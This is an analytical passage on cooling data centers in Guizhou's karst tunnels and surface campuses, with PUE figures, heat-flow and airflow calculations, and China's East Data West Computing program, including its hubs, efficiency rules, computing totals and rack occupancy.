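The wind is strong enough to cool the data center if it supplies V = P/(ρ·c·ΔT) cubic meters of air per second, where P is the heat output in watts, ρ is the air's density, c is its specific heat (about 1,005 J/kg·K), and ΔT is how much the air warms. At Gui'an's altitude of about 1,200 meters, a cubic meter of air weighs about 1.05 kilograms, 13 percent less than at sea level. If the air warms by 12°C, each megawatt of heat requires 79 cubic meters of air per second.

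Foxconn's 6,000 servers, which draw an estimated 2 to 3 MW, would therefore need 160 to 240 cubic meters of air per second. Kuhn reported wind of 2 to 3 meters per second, so an opening of 50 to 120 square meters would be enough. A passage 10 meters wide and 10 meters high falls within that range, which makes the claim plausible for a data center of this size.

The drawback is that cooling depends on the weather. On a 34°C afternoon the servers take in 34°C air, and on a still day fans have to move the air. Tencent's units cost more and use more electricity, but they keep outdoor dust and humidity away from the servers and can include compressors for hot days.

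### Who measured the efficiency of Tencent's tunnels

Published PUE figures for Tencent's tunnels and the T-block modules inside them range from 1.0955 to 1.3. For comparison, Tencent Cloud gives a general figure for its T-block generation of data centers, and Huawei gives one for its surface campus in Gui'an.

| PUE | What it describes | Source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0955 | T-block, 2016 | Ministry institute, via DatacenterDynamics | Probably a one-day test of a prototype |
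| 1.10 | Tencent's tunnels | Vertiv | Design minimum |
| About 1.1 | Tencent's tunnel center | Ministry inspection, via Xinhua | No load or period |
| 1.3 or less | Tencent's tunnel center, 2020 | Hayashi | Upper limit only |
| 1.2 | Tencent's T-block generation | Tencent Cloud | No individual site |
| 1.12 | Huawei's surface campus | Huawei | No load or period |

The 1.0955 figure is the most precise, but it is less relevant to the tunnels than the others. It also appears in *绿色数据中心先进适用技术目录（第一批）*, an official catalogue of green data center technologies, as the result for a container system that the equipment maker ZTE supplied to an unnamed company. According to the catalogue, the figure is a partial PUE, which leaves out some of a site's overhead, and was calculated from one day's electricity use.

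The unnamed company was probably Tencent. Capacity Media's *ZTE and Tencent build energy efficient data centre* reported a PUE of 1.0665 for a container data center that the two companies built together, after tests by a Chinese telecommunications research academy. That figure included the benefit of solar panels, and 1.0955 may be the result without them. If so, 1.0955 is the PUE of a small prototype that the academy tested before digging began at Qixing.

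Vertiv's PUE of 1.10 is the lowest the designers expected, presumably in cold weather with only the fans running. Vertiv also says its system uses 27 percent less energy than conventional chilled-water cooling. If the 27 percent refers to the whole site's energy use, the conventional system would have a PUE of about 1.5. Huawei models newer chilled-water systems at 1.27 to 1.29, and a PUE of 1.10 would save only about 14 percent compared with those.

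The ministry's on-site inspection is the best evidence that the tunnels are efficient. Xinhua calls the resulting PUE of about 1.1 a "maximum", which would normally mean the worst value. This may be a translation error, because Chinese engineers sometimes use "limit PUE" for the best value a site can reach. The official monitoring manual for China's green data center pilots, *国家绿色数据中心试点监测手册* (2016), bases PUE on a full year of metered electricity. Xinhua doesn't say whether the inspectors did the same.

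PUE also depends on how full the halls are. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of airflow, so a fan that moves half as much air needs about an eighth of the power. At low load, the heat exchangers also have spare capacity, and the compressors can stay off longer. Huawei, for example, models a PUE of 1.16 for its units with the computing equipment at 50 percent load. At very low loads PUE rises again, because lighting and transformers use electricity even when the servers are idle.

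A full hall would probably average somewhat more than 1.1 over a year, so Tencent's general figure of 1.2 is safer for planning. For 20 MW of computing equipment, a figure of 1.2 instead of 1.1 means another 2 MW for cooling and other overhead.

Surface sites in Gui'an perform about as well. Huawei's campus, with a PUE of 1.12, filters cold outdoor air, blows it through the equipment rooms and releases it from the roof. Guizhou Daily cites a China Telecom calculation that a cave lowers PUE from 1.3 to 1.2, saving 770 kilowatt-hours out of every 10,000. China Telecom achieved a larger reduction in its ordinary surface buildings, from 1.35 to below 1.2, according to China Daily (2025). Surface buildings can also meet the provincial plan's ceiling of 1.2, reported by China National Radio.

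### How much heat the rock absorbs

The rock around a data center tunnel cools the servers less effectively over time because they heat it continuously. The layer next to the tunnel warms up, and further heat has to pass through it to reach cooler rock. A cave stays cool for a summer visitor because a person gives off only about 100 watts and leaves after an hour.

The standard formula for a flat wall held at a constant temperature is q = kΔT/√(παt), where q is the heat flow into each square meter and t is the time since heating began. For limestone, the conductivity k is about 2.5 W/m·K, and the diffusivity α, which determines how fast heat spreads, is about 1.1×10⁻⁶ m²/s. The rock starts at about 15°C, close to the local average air temperature. If the tunnel surface stays at 30°C, the temperature difference ΔT is 15°C.

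After one year, or 3.16×10⁷ seconds, the square root is about 10.4 and the heat flow is 37.5/10.4, or 3.6 watts per square meter. Five tunnels 15 meters wide, 15 meters high and 200 meters long would have 45,000 square meters of walls and roof, or 60,000 with the floors. If 50,000 square meters of rock absorb heat at this rate, they take up about 0.18 MW, or 0.9 percent of a 20 MW load.

The rock absorbs more heat at first: the formula gives 3.4 MW after one day and 0.6 MW after a month. Because the formula treats the tunnel wall as flat, it somewhat underestimates the later flow, since heat spreads outward in all directions around a tunnel. Correcting for that raises the one-year figure to nearly 0.3 MW. Moving groundwater could carry away more, but even if the total were several times higher, the cooling system would still have to remove almost the entire load.

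The calculated 3.6 watts per square meter is close to a figure reported for an American data center. Iron Mountain, a records storage company, set up an experimental server room called Room 48 in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Computerworld quoted the company's chief engineer as saying that limestone can absorb 1.5 BTUs per square foot. Samson's *The green IT stars of 2010* specifies that this is per hour, which makes the figure 4.7 watts per square meter.

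Room 48 covers 4,100 square feet and can supply 200 watts per square foot, or 820 kilowatts in total. A limestone roof of the same area would absorb only 1.8 kilowatts of heat, about 0.2 percent of that power. Iron Mountain cut cooling energy in the room by 10 to 15 percent, but did so by letting the returning air reach 24°C instead of 21 to 22°C.

### Moving the heat with air or water

The rest of the heat has to leave the hill in air or water. The table applies the airflow formula to Tencent's approximate load and to 1 GW (1,000 MW), a little more than Colossus 2. In these calculations, the air warms by 12°C and the water by 10°C. The intake areas are based on an air speed of 3 meters per second, the maximum Huawei recommends for the filters to work properly.

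| Requirement | 20 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Air per second | 1,600 m³ | 79,000 m³ |
| Air intake area at 3 m/s | 530 m² | 26,000 m² |
| Water per second | 0.5 m³ | 24 m³ |
| Pipe cross-section at 2 m/s, each way | 0.24 m² | 12 m² |

Tencent's tunnels can handle the 20 MW. If each of the five entrances measures 15 by 15 meters, their combined area is 1,125 square meters, and the intakes would fill nearly half of it. This fits Hayashi's observation that ventilation equipment blocked the entrances. The vertical shafts can carry the warm air away.

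The airflow could also be higher on warm days. Lan and colleagues found that a 2.5-kilowatt rack works best with 0.5 cubic meters of air per second when the incoming air is at 27°C. At that rate, 20 MW of racks would need 4,000 cubic meters per second, because the air warms by less than 5°C as it passes through them. Evaporation reduces the airflow needed, since damp air carries away more heat.

Air cooling becomes impractical at 1 GW. The intakes would need the area of about 117 tunnel entrances. Even at 10 meters per second, a strong wind, the air would fill 35 tunnels of Tencent's cross-section on the way in and about as many on the way out. Evaporative cooling might halve these numbers, but the builders would still have to dig dozens of tunnels just for air.

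The heat exchangers also take up room that racks could use. *贵阳某数据中心多种空调形式的应用分析*, a comparison of cooling designs for a data center in Guiyang, found that indirect evaporative cooling saved the most energy but left space for the fewest racks. Huawei, which sells the equipment, claims that the system needs 5 to 10 percent less space overall than chilled water. The units need rooms at least 4.5 meters high, which a 15-meter tunnel with two floors can provide.

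Water carries about 4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms. To remove 20 MW of heat, one pipe 55 centimeters across could bring in cool water and another could take out the warm water. Removing 1 GW would take about 11 pipes 1.2 meters across in each direction, and they would all fit in one or two tunnels.

However, pumping uses energy. Wang (2025), in *Sustainable Cooling Technologies for Data Centers*, attributes 28 percent of a cooling system's energy use to chillers and about two-thirds to pumps and air handlers. Long pipes through a mountain would add to the pumps' share.

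The water also has to release its heat, which can go into the outdoor air or into surface water. China Mobile's Guiyang data center combines chillers, plate heat exchangers and natural cooling, according to China National Radio. In mild weather, the exchangers pass heat to the outdoors and the chillers can be switched off. China Daily's *Lake water tames data center heat* describes a large center in neighboring Hunan that uses water from Dongjiang Lake. Huawei's Gui'an campus also sends part of its heat to waterfalls and lakes.

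An underground lake can help cool a data center. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* describes a system in a Pennsylvania mine that pumps water from a 35-acre (14-hectare) lake to heat exchangers and returns it warmer. Iron Mountain started using the system in 2013, expanded it in 2015 and added a chiller plant on the surface in 2018. The lake stays at about 14°C, but *From the Ground Up* (Henry and Stever, 2026) notes that its cooling capacity is limited.

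Computerworld gives a depth of 1.2 to 2.4 meters for the mine's lake. If the reservoir is that deep and no heat escapes, a 20 MW load would warm it by 10°C in four to eight days, and a 1 GW load would do so in two to four hours.

The air in a closed tunnel could absorb the servers' heat for much less time than that. Five tunnels of the assumed size hold 225,000 cubic meters of air, and 20 MW of heat would warm it by 1°C every 12 seconds. The equipment and walls would slow the rise, but the servers would overheat within minutes. To run a 20 MW load for an hour without outside cooling, a site would need about 1,700 cubic meters of stored water that could warm by 10°C.

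### Humidity and seepage in karst

Cave air is usually close to saturated, although Guizhou Daily presents the constant temperature and humidity inside the mountain as an advantage. Outside air entering a tunnel in summer makes the dampness worse. If that air is at 25°C and 80 percent relative humidity, water condenses on any surface below about 21°C, including fresh rock at 15°C. Heat from the servers eventually warms the nearby walls enough to prevent this, but water can still condense at entrances, in empty halls and on cold pipes.

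Indirect cooling keeps humid outdoor air away from the servers, but the exhaust leaves the heat exchanger almost saturated. Ducts have to carry this exhaust all the way out of the mountain. Otherwise, its moisture will condense on the tunnel walls or the exhaust will return through the intakes.

Seepage depends on the rock overhead. Iron Mountain's mine stays fairly dry because a layer of shale above the limestone sheds water, according to Computerworld, and the operator also dehumidifies the air. Karst in Guizhou often has no such layer, so rain runs down through cracks in the limestone. A server hall there needs a waterproof lining, drains behind it and perhaps pumps. Published descriptions of Qixing mention none of these, although its builders must have dealt with the water.

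The local water can also leave scale inside the cooling units, because karst groundwater contains a lot of dissolved limestone that stays behind when the spray evaporates. Huawei's limit for units with metal exchangers is 100 milligrams of hardness per liter, and karst groundwater usually exceeds it. In Huawei's models, the units use about 1 liter per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 20 MW site would have to treat around 480 cubic meters of water a day.

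### What changes with liquid-cooled AI racks

AI racks produce too much heat for air to remove efficiently. In 2023, liquid cooling let some Chinese data centers raise rack power above 21 kilowatts, according to the official case collection *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例之二*. Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which customers installed in large numbers in 2025, draw roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts.

Guizhou has some dense racks as well. Midea describes a building in Gui'an with 1,590 air-cooled racks, 36 liquid-cooled racks and a total IT load of 15.7 MW. If each air-cooled rack uses its design load of 8 kW, that leaves about 83 kW for each liquid-cooled rack.

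A 130-kilowatt rack would need 10 cubic meters of cooling air per second. That air would move through the rack's front, 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters high, at almost 9 meters per second, compared with about half a meter per second for an 8-kilowatt rack. Three liters of water per second could remove the same heat.

The most common method uses cold plates, metal blocks with liquid channels that sit directly on the chips. The liquid carries the heat to an exchanger, which passes it to a separate water loop leading outdoors. Memory, power supplies and network equipment still give off heat to the air, usually 10 to 20 percent of the total. Air handlers inside the hall can also transfer this heat to the water, so a tunnel would need only enough fresh air for people, batteries and humidity control.

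Liquid cooling also suits Guizhou's climate, because many liquid-cooled servers can use water at 30 to 40°C. With water at 40°C, outdoor air could cool the loop without evaporation or compressors, even at Gui'an's summer maximum of 34°C. Wang gives a PUE of 1.05 to 1.25 for cooling at the chip, compared with 1.40 to 1.65 for air conditioning a whole room.

About 150 racks of 130 kilowatts would produce the same 20 MW of heat as the thousands of ordinary racks in Tencent's tunnels. Cold plates would free a great deal of space inside the hill, but they would not reduce the cooling equipment outside by as much. Cooling 1 GW would take about 600 chillers at the ratio used at Colossus 2. Builders could replace some or all of the chillers with dry coolers, which are simpler and work like large radiators with fans, but these also have to stand in the open air and would cover a large area.

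## 2021 to 2026: the East Data West Computing program

In May 2021, four central agencies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, issued a plan for the East Data West Computing project (东数西算). *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021) made Guizhou one of eight national computing hubs. The grounds for the policy included the cool air and cheap electricity that Guizhou had advertised since 2013.

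### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In February 2022 the agencies approved construction at all eight hubs and announced ten clusters within them. Officials count this as the program's launch. China then had about 5 million standard racks and 130 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds, according to Huanqiu, the website of the newspaper Global Times.

Four of the eight hubs serve populous regions with heavy demand of their own, and the other four take work from the whole country. Jin (2022), in *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*, counts five western hubs because the Chengdu-Chongqing hub is also in the west, but the 2021 plan groups it with the coastal regions. The table follows the list of clusters in Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告*, a study from Tsinghua University.

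| Hub | Clusters | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Regional demand |
| Yangtze River Delta | Delta demonstration zone, Wuhu | Regional demand |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Regional demand |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Regional demand |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | National, non-real-time |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | National, non-real-time |
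| Gansu | Qingyang | National, non-real-time |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | National, non-real-time |

China Daily (2022) reported that the eastern hubs, too, were supposed to move data centers gradually out of the big cities. The Zhangjiakou cluster includes Zhangbei, a county more than 200 kilometers northwest of Beijing with an average temperature of 2.6°C, where Alibaba has run data centers since before the program began. So "east" and "west" are loose labels. Huawei's Wuhu site, which draws more power than its Horinger site, is in an eastern cluster.

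### Which work could move west

The 2021 plan sorts computing by how long a user can wait. Data centers inside cities get the most urgent jobs, such as high-frequency trading, virtual reality and connected vehicles, with a one-way network delay of no more than 10 milliseconds. Clusters can handle video calls, telemedicine, industrial control and AI inference (running a trained model to answer users), with a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds. The four national hubs first take back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup, which don't need an immediate answer.

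Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so in 20 milliseconds it could cover 4,000 kilometers of cable with no equipment along the way. Guiyang is about 1,500 kilometers from Shanghai in a straight line, which light in fiber would cover in about 7.5 milliseconds. In the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies set a goal of keeping the delay between hub clusters to no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. At that ratio, the delay between Guiyang and Shanghai would be about 11 milliseconds. Horinger already had a delay of around 10 milliseconds to Beijing at the end of 2023, according to Li and colleagues.

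Distance alone therefore rules out fewer jobs than the plan's division suggests. Real connections take detours, pass through many switches and sometimes lose data, which must then be resent. They also cost money. In 2022 China Telecom began laying new cables to Qingyang, Zhongwei and Shaoguan, and government departments were pressing the three operators to build direct links between hubs and lower their charges, according to China Securities Journal (2022).

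The 2021 plan does not list AI training among the work for the west, but Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, included it in an April account in China Electronics News (2022). His list also had film rendering, data labeling, bioinformatics, financial backups, medical images that hospitals must keep by law, and disaster recovery centers. He divided data into "hot" data that users need often and "cold" data that they rarely touch, and said 80 percent was cold. He estimated that storing cold data on tape instead of disk would cut storage costs by 73 percent.

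Training suits a remote site because the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same building and the training data has to arrive only once. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, would take less than six hours over a fully used 400-gigabit link, the type that Guizhou inaugurated in 2025. The 2023 action plan made remote training official policy by calling for AI computing centers to concentrate in the western hubs and in places with an established AI industry. Inference suits a remote site only if the application can tolerate the delay. A chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer could run in Guizhou without users noticing 20 extra milliseconds, but a system that controls a factory robot could not tolerate that delay.

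### Rules on efficiency, occupancy and clean power

Clusters originally had to achieve a PUE below 1.25, and hubs as a whole below 1.3. BestHub, a technology website, also gives a minimum rack occupancy of 65 percent for hub data centers. Occupancy is the share of installed racks in use.

These two requirements are related because PUE tends to rise when fewer racks are occupied. According to Wu, the same western data center might have a PUE of 1.5 to 1.6 with half its racks occupied and about 1.3 with 65 percent occupied. Modular cooling units reduce this effect, but a developer who builds too early can still miss both targets.

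The central government tightened the rules in July 2024 with *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan for greener data centers. Its main requirements, most with a deadline of the end of 2025, were:

- a PUE no higher than 1.2 for data center projects in the hubs, and 1.25 for large new or expanded data centers elsewhere
- average rack occupancy of at least 60 percent nationwide
- more than 80 percent green electricity at new data centers in the hubs
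- at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity in the hub regions.

In principle, the plan also bars new clusters and large data centers from cities where existing facilities have been open for at least a year but are less than half occupied. In 2023 the ministries had asked only for closer scrutiny of projects in such places.

In 2025 the National Data Administration, which has overseen the program's data policy since 2023, put the average PUE for the hub clusters at about 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, and the best individual data center at 1.04, according to Huanqiu. The limit applies to new projects, so older buildings can keep the average above it for years.

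Data centers can meet the 80 percent rule with power supplied directly by wind or solar plants, green electricity bought through the grid, or certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. At the end of 2023, renewables supplied about 20 percent of the grid power around Horinger, but data centers there counted 47 percent of their consumption as green, mostly through purchases. A data center in Guizhou would need such purchases too, since less than half of the provincial grid's electricity is clean.

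### The official reasons and the meaning of "security"

Officials have justified the program almost entirely in economic and environmental terms. The Chinese government website quoted a planning agency official at the launch as saying that the west had abundant resources, especially renewable energy, and could meet eastern demand. The year before, Shen Zhulin of the same agency had talked about the free flow of data and smoother economic circulation, according to China Daily's *Computing hubs to boost digital strides* (2021). Another goal in the approval documents was coordinated regional development, which for a province as poor as Guizhou meant investment and tax revenue.

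Shortages of power and land in the east made the argument for building data centers in the west urgent. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou tightened restrictions on new data centers in 2021, and a manager at a large data center company told China Securities Journal that energy approval had become the hardest approval to get. Power cuts that year also hurt the industry. Lü Tianwen, of an association for energy saving in electronics, said electricity cost half as much in the west as in the east, and data centers there needed less of it because the climate was cooler.

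Gartner, a market research company, estimated that electricity accounts for 20 percent of a typical data center's total cost of ownership. Halving the price of electricity would therefore save about 10 percent of the total, before any extra spending on networks.

Protection from military attack is not among the published reasons for the program. One of the 2021 plan's four basic principles is that the system should be 安全可靠, "secure and reliable" (安全 can mean both safety and security). Under this principle, the plan calls for "integrated security safeguards for basic networks, data centers, cloud platforms, data and applications" and for measures to "ensure the security of infrastructure and data". The security tasks listed later in the plan are encryption, removal of personal details from data, certification, and monitoring for leaks and abnormal data flows. Infrastructure security could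 in theory include protection against bombs, but the plan does not mention shelters, blast protection or building underground.

Later documents use the word in much the same way. The 2023 action plan refers to "network, application, and production chain security", where production chain security concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. The plan also sets a target of complete disaster recovery coverage for core and important data in key industries, which would help as much after a fire or flood as after an attack. In October 2026, Xinhuanet mentioned stable geology as one of the west's advantages, alongside energy and climate. The geological advantage concerns earthquakes and landslides.

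*Energy and AI Coordination in the Eastern Data Western Computing Plan*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, calls the program a strategic economic and geopolitical move. It describes a rivalry over computing capacity, in which a country can compete using ordinary buildings. Military planners may have had unpublished reasons, but the program's layout is an odd one for surviving an attack. Spreading data centers over eight regions reduces the harm from any single strike, but the rules gather the large ones into ten clusters, normally just one in each of the four national hubs.

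### National totals and the 2030 target

Officials have reported rapid growth in AI computing since the launch, in figures that do not all count the same thing.

| Date | EFLOPS | Computing counted | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 130 | All types | None |
| 2025 target, set in 2023 | More than 300 | All types | None |
| August 2025 | 780 | Intelligent only | None |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | Intelligent only | FP16 |
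| 2030 target | 9,800 | Intelligent only | None |

The first two rows cannot show how much AI computing grew. Intelligent computing was to make up only 35 percent of the 2025 target, or 105 EFLOPS, and Chinese totals for all types of computing have often been measured at 32-bit precision, at which AI chips are much slower than at 16-bit.

The next two rows look more comparable. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, announced the 780 EFLOPS at Guiyang's big data expo, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The eight hubs had 620 of them, or about 79 percent. Seven months later the total was 1,880 EFLOPS, with more than 80 percent in the hubs, according to CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster. The hubs' share barely changed, which suggests the two figures describe roughly the same kind of computing.

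If both figures are for FP16, China added 1,100 EFLOPS between the announcements. That equals about 1.1 million H100s, as much as all of Colossus 2, or 1.5 million Ascend chips of the type Huawei installed at Horinger. The increase may be real, particularly if the August figure was some months old when it was announced. But a switch to FP16 or a more complete count could explain part of it, so 140 percent is best treated as an upper estimate of the growth.

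In March 2026 China's official computing total was about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, 1.7 times the capacity of Colossus 2 alone that November. China's total would need about 1,600 MW of IT power with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 4,000 MW at Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, or 7,000 MW with Wuhu's older mix of chips. Because domestic chips make up much of the stock, the actual requirement is probably closer to the higher estimates.

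The national plan for the information and communications industry sets a 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, according to Xinhuanet. If that figure is also FP16, it is about nine times the capacity of Colossus 2 as of November 2026 and requires growth of only 42 percent a year from March 2026. That is surprisingly low compared with the growth reported for the previous year. One possible explanation is that Chinese planners often choose goals they are sure to exceed. They passed the 2025 target for intelligent computing several times over, if the figures are at all comparable. Another is that they expect a shortage of chips, which would limit the hubs however much power and land they have.

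### Qingyang's rise

Qingyang, in eastern Gansu, was the last hub cluster to start and has grown the fastest. Xinhuanet reported that it had 306 EFLOPS in October 2026, compared with 179 for all of Guizhou. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reported just over 100 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and an official expectation of more than 150 for 2026. By these figures, Qingyang would have tripled its computing in ten months and doubled its target, though the earlier figure covers intelligent computing and the later one covers all computing.

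The number of racks in Qingyang gives some reason for caution about the 306 EFLOPS figure. The city has a little over 110,000 standard racks in operation, which would draw 275 MW at the usual 2.5 kilowatts each. At FP16, 306 EFLOPS is about 309,000 H100-equivalents, so each would have only 890 watts. That is close to the 850 watts at Colossus 2, which uses some of Nvidia's most efficient chips, and less than half the 2,100 watts at Huawei's Horinger site. Chips like Huawei's would need about 650 MW to deliver the same computing.

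Several explanations are possible. Qingyang may have many advanced Nvidia chips, or its officials may calculate computing power at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the result for chips that support it. They may also have counted physical racks as standard ones. An Alibaba data center at Zhangbei has 3,000 racks for 37 megawatts of computing equipment, or more than 12 kilowatts per rack, so one physical rack there equals nearly five standard racks. Qingyang probably leads Guizhou, but the size of its lead will remain uncertain until it publishes the precision it used and its power use.

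Rack counts are an even poorer measure of AI capacity. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, had more than 230,000 racks by October 2026, twice as many as Qingyang, and takes much of its work from the Beijing region. At the end of 2023, the Horinger New Area had 177,000 racks totaling 2.6 EFLOPS. By the official figures, an average rack in Qingyang now has nearly 200 times the computing capacity of one in Horinger then.

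Qingyang has no comparable history of tunnel data centers, and Hu and Ma attribute its growth to energy, location and policy support. The city has more than 10,000 MW of clean generating capacity, and its data centers can get over 90 percent of their power from renewables. Developers plan nearly 390,000 racks there, including racks for a 36.6 billion yuan ($5.3 billion) cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips.

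That price shows why the amount of power available may matter more than its cost. The project, including buildings and other equipment, comes to 366,000 yuan per chip. If each chip needs as much power as those at Horinger, about 1.5 kilowatts, with a PUE of 1.2 and electricity at 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it will use about 26,000 yuan of electricity in five years. Doubling the electricity price would add only 7 percent to the project's cost. A developer could afford that, but could not run 100,000 chips on a site without both a 180 MW connection and permission to use it.

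Other hubs compete on the same terms. Inner Mongolia promised the Horinger cluster stable low power prices and at least 80 percent green electricity in its 2024 incentives, *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见*. AI centers that cost more than 10 billion yuan and exceed 10 EFLOPS can also receive allocations for new wind or solar capacity. Li and colleagues found that data centers in the Horinger New Area paid 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the lowest price in the country, while those in Zhongwei paid 0.345 yuan.

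Energy can matter more than hub status. Xinjiang, in the far northwest, is not one of the eight hubs, but Chongqing is helping to build computing bases there and will bring the capacity into its own system. The city's 2026 plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, aims for 100 EFLOPS of dispatchable AI computing by 2027 and cites the west's green energy as the advantage to use. Chongqing is looking for computing more than 2,000 kilometers away even though it is very mountainous and dug a great many air-raid shelters in the twentieth century.

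### Empty racks

Concerns about overbuilding date back to the start of the program. The 2021 plan warned against a rush that would leave supply and demand out of balance. At the launch, Pan Yue, an economist at Xiamen University, said there was already overcrowding in the east and unused facilities in the west, according to Huanqiu.

The most detailed occupancy figures come from Li and colleagues, who collected data for the end of 2023 from government sources and interviews with operators. The table shows the five areas that ranked highest in their index.

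| Area | Racks | Occupied | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger New Area | 177,000 | 60.9% | 1.21 |
| Gui'an | 153,000 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Zhongwei | 87,000 | 89.6% | 1.25 |
| Zhangbei | 79,000 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Jining, Inner Mongolia | 38,000 | 67.5% | 1.21 |

Together these areas had 534,000 racks, of which about 167,000, or 31 percent, were empty. Horinger and Gui'an, the two areas with the most racks, were below the 65 percent requirement. A research center in Horinger co-produced the study, which ranked Horinger first, and some of the study's figures for advanced computing are inconsistent. But the occupancy rates are unflattering, so there is no obvious reason to think that the study exaggerates the problem.

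Li and colleagues also singled out low occupancy outside the far west, in Shaoguan, which serves the rich cities of Guangdong, and in Jianyang, near Chengdu. Both places are close to their customers, so network delay cannot be the main explanation there.

Part of the gap exists because new buildings take time to fill. China Mobile's data center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, was 90 percent full in its first phase but only 55 percent full in the four second-phase buildings then open. The company had installed 15,300 of the 204,000 standard racks it planned for the whole campus, and a site like this will look underused for years even if sales go well.

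Many of the empty racks have too little power and cooling for AI servers, which is a more lasting problem. So China can have hundreds of thousands of vacant racks and still lack room for AI chips. Wu expected the average power per rack to rise from 4.5 to 8.5 kilowatts, which would cut the cost per kilowatt by 68 percent and make the older rooms even less attractive.

Occupancy also doesn't measure how much the installed machines are used. A rack full of AI servers counts as occupied even if its owner finds customers for only a few hours a day. Recent evidence about use is mostly indirect. The July 2024 rules would have had little purpose if half-empty data centers were rare, and under them the use of computing resources in the hubs was supposed to rise well above the national average. In its June 2026 plan, Chongqing still promised to raise the use of general-purpose computing significantly,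 but for AI computing it emphasized adding capacity. This suggests that the worst surplus is now in general-purpose servers.

### The national monitoring and dispatch platform

The government's main response has been to connect the data centers so that customers anywhere can find spare capacity. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that five government bodies, including the planning agency and the National Data Administration, issued a plan for a national computing network in December 2023. In an interview, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), officials said a national dispatch system would link the existing regional, provincial and city platforms. Those platforms were small at the end of 2023, when the one for the Gui'an cluster could dispatch 0.77 EFLOPS and two in Suzhou, one of them unfinished, could dispatch a combined 0.4 EFLOPS.

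The national system is now far larger. Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, hosts a test platform that covers all ten clusters and some areas outside the hubs, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a People's Daily article republished by the Hunan provincial government. By the end of March 2026, the platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, about 72 percent of the country's total.

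In principle, dispatch works in three steps. Data centers report what chips they have, where the chips are and how busy they are. A customer submits a job with its deadline, budget and chip requirements. The scheduler then sends urgent work to a nearby site, and a training run or film rendering to wherever capacity is available and cheap.

So far, the 1,370 EFLOPS figure mainly measures the computing capacity that the platform can monitor. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on computing networks, called the monitoring system the network's "eyes" and described visibility as a prerequisite for scheduling. The platform can detect that a cluster in Gansu is idle without necessarily having the authority to use it, because the owner may have promised the chips to one customer or want a higher price than anyone will pay.

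Incompatible hardware is another obstacle. Software written for Nvidia chips usually needs changes before it runs well on Huawei's, and a large model may not run at all at a site with too little memory or slow internal links. A national standards committee has issued nine technical documents on the network. The industry ministry's action plan for linking public computing, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for common standards and identifiers by 2026 and for standardized connections among the country's public computing resources by 2028.

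Even a perfect dispatcher could not turn scattered clusters into one large AI training site, because it can send a whole job to Qingyang or Gui'an but cannot bring the chips for a training run close together. Ten idle clusters of 1,000 chips can run ten medium-sized jobs, but they are a poor substitute for 10,000 chips in one place. Dispatch helps most with rendering, data processing and inference, which divide easily into independent pieces. That work could also move elsewhere if a data center failed, although officials promote the platform as a way to use computing more efficiently. Liu Liehong said in April 2026 that the emphasis was shifting from adding resources to getting more out of the whole system.

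## 2023 to 2026: AI computing spreads across Guizhou's surface campuses

Guizhou had very little AI computing when East Data West Computing began. China Telecom's Gui'an campus had 2 PFLOPS in 2022, the peak performance of about two H100 chips, according to Guizhou Daily. Guiyang Daily (2025) reported that in 2023 Huawei started work on its largest AI computing center, and that China Telecom and the province finished their own centers soon afterwards. By the end of July 2026, AI machines supplied 98 percent of the province's official computing capacity, according to Tianyan News.

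The new machines went into ordinary buildings. Xinhuanet described rows of factory-like buildings among the mountains, and China National Radio reported that they were in the valleys. No published account identifies an AI center built inside rock in Guizhou since 2023.

### Huawei's town and its newer sites

Huawei's main campus stands on a hill less than 100 meters from Tencent's tunnels, according to Mu. Huawei built on the surface even though the rock is much the same as where Tencent tunneled. AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes a clock tower, a multi-arched bridge and a low, permanent hum. Gary Zhexi Zhang visited in May 2023 and saw that the campus's apparent windows are air vents. The moat around the campus is part of the cooling system. Zhang writes that the site covers almost 75 acres (30 hectares) and has room for nearly a million servers,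 well above the 600,000 in earlier plans.

By October 2024, Huawei's AI center in Gui'an had more than 110,000 of the company's Ascend chips, in halls that Mu compares to a warehouse. Huawei signed its agreement to build an AI base there only on March 30, 2024, according to Guiyang Daily, so it had probably begun installing the chips in existing buildings before then. That would also explain the 2023 starting date.

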